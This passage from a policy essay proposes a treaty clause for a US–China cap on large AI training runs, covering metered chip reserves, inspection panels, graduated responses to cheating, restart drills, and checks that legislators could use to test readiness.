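A secret reserve is harder for a rival to sabotage, but it deters nobody and looks like a violation when someone finds it. Declaring and inspecting the reserve avoids both problems. According to Chatham House, however, China cannot accept outsiders' access to confidential model weights and training processes. Meters outside the chips might partly overcome this obstacle, because they measure electricity without accessing the weights. They would be less reliable at detecting training spread over many small sites, a growing practice that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes as a challenge for inspectors.

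Companies own the chips and employ the people, so they can maintain the reserve more cheaply than a government could. But they would also profit from resuming, so a sensible division would leave the data centres with the companies and give the government the stored weights and the sole authority to order a restart. The US government could not combine this arrangement with the shared chip licences that Scher and colleagues mention, because an American restart would then need Chinese consent.

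If a rival openly leaves the agreement, the obvious response is to restart at full speed. For lesser violations, a stepwise response would fill the gap that the LTBT left between a diplomatic note and a return to atmospheric tests. Finke imagines an agreement that ends through a series of increases in the compute limit, and the same idea could work in response to cheating. If China secretly trained a model with 10²⁵ operations, the United States could train models with up to 10²⁵ operations, then return to the cap once China did.

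The hardest choice is probably who confirms the violation. If the president decides alone, as in 1963, the response can be quick, but other countries have little reason to believe the accusation. A joint council gives the accused government a veto. An independent panel with a deadline is slower than a president but faster than a council that cannot agree.

A panel would still depend on what its hosts let it see and publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which cooperated with the assessment, redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and a treaty panel should have at least the same right.

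The clause should also treat suspension separately from withdrawal. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, roughly the time it took to build the fastest big data centre so far. If a country had to give the same notice before responding to a violation, it would gain nothing from being able to react in two months. With a two-month detection lag, the total delay would be six months, and the violator's advantage would be 2.4-fold instead of 1.8-fold.

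Crews could hold drills without exceeding the cap. With 10,000 chips, a crew could switch a data centre from serving customers to training, run it for a day and stop. Inspectors could choose the date and delete the resulting model. A one-day drill would test the changeover, the connections and the staff, but it would not reveal the breakdowns that come in the third week of a long run.

The parties could report how they divide their compute, as Anthropic has done in a published snapshot. They could also train a model of fixed size each year and report its pretraining loss, which Kaplan considers a good forecast of a model's strength before reinforcement learning. If the loss fell quickly, legislators would know that the cap was getting looser.

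An end date makes the cap easier to accept, and nobody can argue about whether it has arrived. But Finke warns that developers who expect a limit to lapse may spend the last months preparing for large runs, and that the date gives interested parties a moment to lobby. A fixed date for a vote on renewal, with no automatic return to large runs, would reduce the preparation more than the lobbying.

A clause based on these choices might read as follows.

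> 1. Each party may keep a declared reserve of AI chips, up to an agreed number, to resume training above the limit. Inspectors may meter the reserve's electricity at all times.
> 2. A party that suspects a violation shall raise it through the incident channel. The other party shall admit inspectors to the suspected site within 24 hours.
> 3. A technical panel shall report within 30 days how likely a violation is, and what evidence it could not see or publish.
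> 4. If the panel finds a violation, or if the accused party refuses entry, the complaining party may at once train models as large as those the panel believes the accused party has trained. If the panel cannot judge their size, the complaining party may train models up to ten times the limit.
> 5. The complaining party shall return to the limit when the panel finds that the violation has ended.
> 6. Each party shall hold one restart drill a year, below the limit, on a date the inspectors choose.
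> 7. The parties shall revise the size of the reserves and the target reaction times every year.

The incident channel could be the AI hotline agreed at the September summit, as reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The two governments meant it for accidents, but either could use it to ask about a suspicious data centre before accusing anyone.

### Checks a legislator could apply

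The table presents the standards that Taylor and Gilpatric gave senators in 1963 as questions that a congressional committee could ask officials every year.

| Standard in 1963 | Question for AI | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| A: tests that serve as many purposes of unrestricted testing as feasible | How far would permitted research reduce a violator's advantage? | The yearly loss on a model of fixed size |
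| B: programmes that keep able people | How many of the people who have led a large training run still work on permitted research? | Resignations, unfilled posts and the date of each person's last large run |
| C: target times for resuming | How long did the last drill take? | The time from the order to full-speed training, measured by outsiders |
| C: a single plan for all agencies | Who gives the order, and which companies must obey it? | Signed contracts and the name of one responsible official |
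| C: periodic review | Has anyone lengthened a target since last year, and why? | The date of the change and the date of any budget cut |
| D: detection improved where "feasible and remunerative" | How long does a hidden run go unnoticed? | Results of trials in which a friendly team tries to hide one |

The question about lengthened targets is based on the 1969 cuts, when the agencies reduced spending and then rewrote the standard. A committee that asks only whether officials meet the current target would not learn that the target had been lengthened.

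The trials in the last row would be the most useful addition. A team at an American data centre could disguise a small training run as customer service, and the committee could learn how many days the monitors took to find it. The trial would not measure how long a hidden site abroad could escape notice, so the committee should ask the intelligence agencies to estimate that separately.

### How the clause could fail

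False alarms would be common even with good instruments. Suppose meters monitor 100 data centres, and each site produces a false alarm once in a hundred years on average. The system then produces an average of one false alarm a year. If the yearly chance of a real violation is 5 per cent and the meters detect 90 per cent of violations, only about 4 per cent of alarms are real.

A second, independent check makes alarms much more reliable. If it confirms 90 per cent of real violations and wrongly confirms 5 per cent of false alarms, then 45 per cent of the alarms that pass it are real. After a third check of the same quality, 94 per cent are. If each check takes two weeks, the two together add a month to the detection lag and raise the violator's advantage by 16 per cent. That is a small disadvantage compared with breaking the agreement by mistake. But all three stages together would confirm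 only 73 per cent of real violations. Warning signs would be officials treating a first alarm as proof, or a long series of alarms that nobody checks.

A party could use its reserve to violate the agreement. For example, a data centre that officially serves customers might train a new model at night. Inspectors could compare its electricity use with its sales and ask why engineers with experience of large training runs work there. They should be equally suspicious if a party starts to delay installing meters or keeps moving chips between sites.

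Companies that hold the reserve would have a financial reason to believe that China is cheating. Finke expects developers to put substantial effort into satisfying any condition for relaxing the limits, whatever its purpose. Legislators should worry if most allegations of Chinese cheating came from firms that wanted to train larger models, or if those firms bought chips suited to training shortly before a renewal vote.

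Staff would leave, as Kennedy and the Joint Chiefs expected weapons scientists to. The first sign might be a drill that succeeded only because a retired engineer came back for the day. Pay would not solve this completely, because even well-paid people get out of practice when they have not run a large training job for three years.

Officials might also keep quoting a two-month reaction time that nobody has tried to meet. This failure is the easiest to spot, because a committee needs to know only when the last drill took place, whether the crew had advance notice, and whether the data centre had paying customers at the time. If officials postpone drills because customers object to losing service, the reserve is not really available.

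### When it is better to have no clause

Readiness helps little unless the months it saves decide the outcome. Suppose it cuts the reaction time from six months to two. With a two-month detection lag, the total delay falls from eight months to four. If a six-month lead would be decisive, readiness keeps the other side from gaining one. If a two-month lead would be decisive, the complying side is too late either way, and if only a two-year lead would be, it can respond in time without a reserve. With a one-year detection lag, the delay falls from 18 months to 14, which is still far too long to prevent a six-month lead. The money for readiness would then do more good if spent on detection, as in the break-even model.

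A restart might also be more dangerous than the violation. Gan assumes that developing AI at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe in the main example and 25 per cent in a milder version, and finds that a government restarts when recovering its position is worth the extra cost and risk. Someone who believed the higher figure would have to fear Chinese dominance enormously to see a second racing programme as an improvement. They should prefer a clause that provides for sanctions or for disabling the violator's chips.

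The clause is also of little use if both governments would sign without it. Its main political use is to win over doubters, as Safeguard C helped to do with the Joint Chiefs. If doubters object that nobody can verify the cap, they may accept the clause and still vote against the agreement, as senators did with the safeguards of 1999.

However, both countries would still be ready to resume without the clause. As long as data centres keep serving customers, both could return to large training runs within weeks, with no ceiling on their reserves and no agreed way to answer an accusation. A government that thinks a quick restart is too dangerous would have to negotiate over the chips themselves.
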